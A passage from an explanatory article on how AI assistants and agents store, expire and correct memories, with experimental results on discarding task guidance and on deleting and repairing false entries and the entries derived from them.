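- draw up a broader plan from successful attempts;
- write warnings based on failed attempts.

To choose, the software finds up to ten similar past tasks and gives each option a score:

score = average past reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of similar tasks, and *n* is how many of them used that option. The reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the agent made an extra call to the language model to write guidance. More similar and more recent tasks count for more. The second part of the formula gives a larger bonus to options the agent has rarely tried. With ten similar tasks, an option used twice gets a bonus of 0.54, and one used four times gets 0.38.

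The paper illustrates the process with an invented task, heating an egg and putting it on the dining table. In one earlier log, the agent tried to heat a tomato without picking it up first. In another, it put a potato on the table before heating it. Based on these failures, the agent writes a warning to hold the object before heating it and to heat it before moving it to the table. After the task, it saves its actions and the result but not the warning.

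Wang and colleagues compared this design with three others. Trajectory memory keeps only the logs, abstraction memory keeps only the lessons, and joint memory keeps both. Each agent attempted 500 training tasks over ten rounds, and then tasks it had not trained on. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model and tasks | Trajectory | Abstraction | Joint | Anti-Persistence |
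|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, household | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama, shopping | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama, science | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen, household | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, shopping | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen, science | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma, household | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma, shopping | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
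| Gemma, science | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine settings. With Gemma, it lost to joint memory on the science tasks and to Reflexion on the household tasks, where it scored 97.3% to Reflexion's 98.0%. Reflexion is an older method in which the agent keeps written reflections on its attempts. Both losses amount to about one task per run, so they are close to ties. Anti-Persistence's win over trajectory memory on the shopping tasks with Llama is also close to a tie.

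The extra guidance did not raise the average number of model calls. Across the nine settings, Anti-Persistence averaged 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for trajectory memory and 10.2 for abstraction memory, though it used more calls than trajectory memory in five of the nine.

The results may somewhat overstate the design's benefit, because its advantage sometimes depended on the exact settings. The researchers tried eight other values for how many logs the agent reads, how many similar tasks it compares and how quickly old results lose weight. With Qwen on the shopping tasks, all eight gave success rates between 44.7% and 50.0%, below the 50.7% for trajectory memory. On the household tasks, though, all eight beat trajectory memory.

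Part of the gain also comes from choosing well among the four options, which is unrelated to discarding lessons. The earlier comparison, in which the same agent either discarded or stored its guidance, is better evidence that discarding helps.

### Why errors in the logs can return

Discarding the guidance leaves misleading records in the logs. The shopping agent that always bought the first search result would still have its lucky purchases logged as successes. It could derive the same bad rule from them, because a success shows only that the whole attempt worked, not that every step was sensible.

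Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still reproduce errors this way. Their design only prevents the agent from storing a lesson and reusing it directly.

Discarding guidance may even make such an error harder to trace. An auditor who finds that a rule was wrong will want to know which logs the agent produced while following it. The system could keep old guidance in an archive that auditors can read but the agent can't. It could then leave out the affected logs when it writes new guidance.

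It is also uncertain how well the design would suit a personal assistant. The simulated tasks had automatic signals of success or failure, but an assistant that recommends a hotel may never find out how the stay went. For facts about a user, the nearest equivalent is to store "10 March: user says she is pregnant" and work out in December what that implies by then. This seems sensible, and original records also did better than rewritten lessons in the experiments on consolidation, but Wang and colleagues didn't test personal facts. The system would also have to keep more of what users say, which is bad for their privacy.

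### Asking before acting

In the "PE" case, one question to the patient would have exposed the error before the scan. An assistant could ask the user a similar question before it spends money, deletes files or gives advice about medicines. It would show the user the entry it plans to rely on, with its date, and ask whether the entry is still correct.

*Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a study of how hearsay becomes confident fact in AI memory, includes two agents with related designs. One approves or denies expenses and can refer a request to someone else if it can't reliably determine the remaining budget. The other controls access to files, and in one version its instructions warn that its memory may be unreliable and tell it to check a company directory before deciding.

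The second design is safer where an authoritative record exists, because a directory check doesn't depend on the agent having doubts. The budget agent has to notice that it is unsure, and it has no reason to doubt a false entry that is worded confidently. The directory check also takes none of the user's time. But no directory lists a user's travel plans or what medicines their father takes, so the assistant has to ask about those.

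A rough rule is to ask when:

chance that the entry is wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

If an entry about travel dates has a 2% chance of being wrong and changing the flight would cost $300, the expected loss is $6, so it is worth taking ten seconds to ask the user to confirm the dates. A restaurant suggestion isn't worth a question because the user can ignore it. Too many questions would also train people to click "yes" without reading, much as busy clinicians sign notes they haven't checked.

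Asking "When is your trip?" is a better check than asking "Your trip is in May, right?", because a distracted user may just agree with the second.

The rule should not be stored as an ordinary memory entry. Cerruti and colleagues cite an email agent that lost its instruction to ask before deleting. The instruction would have survived as a rule in the software that carries out the deletions.

### Expiry

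At least one commercial assistant deletes any memory that its user hasn't restated for 12 months. Under this rule, the pregnancy entry from March would stay active until the following March. The rule could delete an entry about a gluten allergy, since few people mention an allergy every year to an assistant that has already recorded it.

Only a new statement of the fact from the user should reset an entry's expiration date. If the assistant's own repetition also counted, each use of a false entry could extend it. Under that rule, "PE" would never have expired, because clinicians kept carrying it forward.

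Expiry dates suit facts with a natural end, such as a trip, a deadline or a pregnancy. If an entry was false from the start, an expiry date only limits how long it lasts.

The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems that offer alternatives to deleting an expired entry. ScrapMem gradually lowers the resolution of old material, so the fine detail goes first. This saves space, but the lost detail could be the date that shows an entry is old. Kumiho keeps every version of an entry and labels the current one. Ordinary searches leave out the old versions unless someone asks for them. Kumiho's approach would work better for the past pregnancy.

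### Limits on what the system stores

An assistant can avoid repeating some errors by not storing certain kinds of information. Anthropic states that Claude does not save identification numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even for users who allow it to store sensitive topics, and Claude tells users when these limits stop it from saving something. The limits protect privacy and also prevent some particularly harmful mistakes, such as storing a false criminal record.

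For lessons from past tasks, the system can limit storage by quality. Qi, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *When Not to Write Memory* that deciding when an agent should refuse to write a memory is an important part of safety. Their concern is that correlated logs may repeat an observation without adding independent evidence for it. Ten logs from an agent that followed the same bad rule are a bit like ten copies of one physician's note. A sensible system would look for evidence from attempts that didn't use the rule.

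Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a stronger model, screen each new lesson from Qwen's shopping tasks before the agent stored it. The success rate with abstraction memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. These are single comparisons without error estimates, but they suggest that even approved lessons can be worse than guidance written for the task at hand.

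Strict limits make less sense for most personal facts. In the extraction tests, omissions were already a bigger problem than wrong updates, and a filter strict enough to exclude doubtful facts would also exclude some true ones.

### Sessions without memory

The closest counterpart to a ban on copying is a session in which the assistant can't read its memory. ChatGPT users can start one by selecting "Unpersonalized" when they open a temporary chat, and they can't change the choice once the conversation starts. Claude users can pause memory, which keeps existing memories stored but stops Claude from using them or creating new ones, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*.

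This removes the influence of stored errors, apart from any the user repeats, but it also removes everything useful. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents without memory did worse on average than agents with any of the four designs in the table. A user would have to explain their allergy, family and current projects in every conversation, and might forget one. Steinkamp and colleagues' warning about a copying ban also applies, because the information still exists but is no longer where the reader needs it.

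An occasional session without memory could be a good second opinion. For example, a user who gets a strangely cautious exercise plan could ask for another with memory turned off. If the second plan is quite different, a stored entry may be the reason, although models also vary from one answer to the next. Nobody appears to have tested how often this would reveal an error.

ChatGPT's temporary chats never create or update memories, even when the user lets them read existing ones. So if a user corrects a false fact in a temporary chat, the false entry stays in memory. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes a regular one, and ChatGPT may then use it to personalise future replies.

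A milder option is to divide the memory. According to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?*, each project in Claude has its own memory space. This should keep an error made in one project out of the others, but a user may have to correct the same fact in more than one place.

### Correcting an error: delete the entry

Suppose an assistant has stored "User takes warfarin", when it is the user's father who takes it. A full correction takes four steps, and the first is to delete or replace the entry.

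Asking an assistant to forget something often doesn't work. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, as well as models that read the whole conversation, on 135 requests to forget something. Each conversation had a second version without the request, so a system got no credit for "forgetting" a fact it had never stored. No system fully passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%) with any of the models tested.

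The simplest system could not delete anything and stored the request to forget as one more message. SimpleMem writes its notes once and never edits them, and LightMem doesn't revise its memory during the conversation. Mem0 can update entries, but when it failed, it usually repeated word for word the fact it had been asked to forget. With one model, LangMem also deleted facts nobody had asked it to forget, such as a street address.

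The 1.5% figure understates how well these systems can correct errors. To pass, a system had to withstand five kinds of trick question designed to extract the fact, and still answer questions about unrelated facts. That is a reasonable standard for keeping a secret, but for an error it matters more whether the assistant now uses the right value. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time when users asked it to replace a fact instead of just forgetting it. However, the old value often remained in memory and came back in response to the trick questions.

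When users correct an error, they should state the correct fact: "My father takes warfarin. I don't." If the product lets them open its memory settings, they should also check there that the old entry is gone.

### Find the entries that came from it

Deleting a false entry doesn't remove other entries that the assistant may already have based on it, such as "Avoid ibuprofen in advice to the user".

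*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how outdated conclusions in memory affect an assistant's accuracy. A simulated supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, six of them false, and stored conclusions based on them. The researchers later corrected the false facts. On 462 questions asked afterwards, accuracy was 90.7% when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% when they removed it. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so it was the content of the old conclusion that lowered accuracy.

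To find derived entries, the system has to record what each one came from. But a complete record may be unnecessary, because many conclusions survive a correction. Suppose a supplier counts as reliable if it has either a safety certificate or a government contract, and it appears to have both. If the certificate turns out to be false, the supplier still counts as reliable because of the contract. In this experiment, only about a quarter of the entries that depended on a corrected fact needed repair.

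Chae and colleagues had a language model link each conclusion only to the facts that materially supported it. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these links reached about half of all derived entries. At every chain length, though, it reached between 95% and 100% of the entries that were now wrong, while the same number of randomly chosen links reached only about two-thirds of them. The model's links worked because they nearly always included enough facts to guarantee the conclusion, so the conclusion could become wrong only if one of those facts did.

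These were true-or-false facts connected by known rules. No such rule covers "prefers gentle exercise". The user may have said it because of a pregnancy, a bad knee or both, and the system may have to ask why.

Once the system has found the affected entries, it can withdraw them all before repairing any. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this order with a system that takes every derived entry out of use, tries to rebuild the useful ones from evidence that still holds, and restores only those that pass a check. After corrections, the system restored 45% of the repairable entries in one set of tasks and 33% in another. The repairs took 57% to 76% as much work as rebuilding everything would have.

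Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries in use, while the new system left none. The zero follows from the design, because the researchers gave the system a complete record of which entries were derived from which. The other systems' figures include every derived entry, even any that were still correct, so they overstate the number of errors.

If the system withdraws entries before checking them, it avoids acting on wrong ones but temporarily loses any that are correct. That is usually the safer choice for advice about medicines. For a user's taste in films, the system could keep using the entries while it checks them.

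Looking for errors isn't enough to remove private information, because a correct entry derived from that information can also reveal it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives the example of a user who deletes the statement that they live in Paris, but later replies still make the city obvious. Her system deletes every reply that the model wrote with the original message in its context, then every reply written with one of those in its context, and so on. If each reply's context includes the previous exchange, deleting one message means deleting everything after it. To avoid this, the system gives the model at most five relevant messages at a time.

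Facts that follow from a chain of relations can be especially hard to remove. *MemCut* (2026) found that after a clean-up, these were the easiest facts to recover in 12 of 16 test set-ups.

### Record the correction

If an assistant simply deletes a false fact from its memory, a later reader can't tell that the fact was false. For the same reason, a negative allergy test recorded in a medical record is safer than a blank. The assistant could replace the false fact with a correction, such as "5 December: the user has never taken warfarin. An earlier entry confused the user with their father."

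A corrected memory can go wrong again. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory recorded that it was in the bathroom with a metal pot full of an unknown substance, when it was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. One update corrected the room but kept the mistake about the pot. A later update made the room wrong again, although the agent hadn't moved. The claim about the pot became vague and then disappeared, without any explicit correction. This is one example the researchers selected, but it shows why a correction should be a protected entry that ordinary consolidation can't rewrite.

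A recorded correction could reintroduce the error it corrects. It still contains the words "user" and "warfarin", and a careless summary might drop "never". Storing the status, such as "refuted", in a separate field would be safer than relying on the sentence alone.

A correction is also the wrong way to handle a secret, because it would repeat what the user wanted removed. For this reason, Ohrimenko's system leaves deletion requests out of the history by default. So an assistant needs to know whether a user who says "forget that" means "this is false" or "I don't want you to have this", and it may have to ask.

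### Stop old chats from restoring it

The last step is to keep the system from learning the error again from its source. In current assistants, deleting something in one place often leaves it in another:

| What the user does | What goes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT | The entry, though OpenAI may keep a log for up to 30 days | Mentions in past chats |
| Deletes a chat in ChatGPT | The chat, from view at once and normally from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | A separate saved memory drawn from it |
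| Deletes a conversation in Claude | The conversation, from view at once and from back-end systems within 30 days | Memory entries drawn from it |
| Resets Claude's memory | All stored memories, including those for projects, permanently | Not applicable to a single error |
| Deletes a saved memory in Microsoft's Copilot | The entry | The fact in the old chat |
| Deletes a single prompt in Gemini | The prompt | Replies that reveal what it said |

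The deletion periods come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, which allows longer storage for security or legal reasons, and Anthropic's *Delete or rename a conversation*. The last two rows come from examples that Ohrimenko recorded. In the Copilot example, she deleted the saved memory and asked the assistant to forget the fact. Copilot agreed but mentioned the fact later in the conversation. ChatGPT also brought up a fact right after a request to forget it. These are individual demonstrations, which she reported to the companies, and the products may have changed since.

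OpenAI tells users who want to remove something from ChatGPT completely to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail. Turning memory off isn't enough, because it leaves past chats in place and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory on again.

This is a lot of work for one false entry, and deleting a whole chat can destroy things the user wants to keep. It may also destroy the evidence that the entry is wrong, because the original chat could be the only place where the user wrote "my father takes warfarin".

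A better rule might be to keep the chat but let only newer evidence overturn a correction. If the user corrects the entry on 5 December, the system could ignore any earlier mention of the user taking warfarin. If the user says in January that a doctor has prescribed it, the system would accept the new fact. This allows for cases like the hospital patient who lost a penicillin allergy label and then developed a rash. The rule needs the date of the original statement, because a summary written in January from an October chat would otherwise look like new evidence. The rule is untested, but a developer could plant a false fact in old chats, correct it, and count how often it returns after each round of consolidation.
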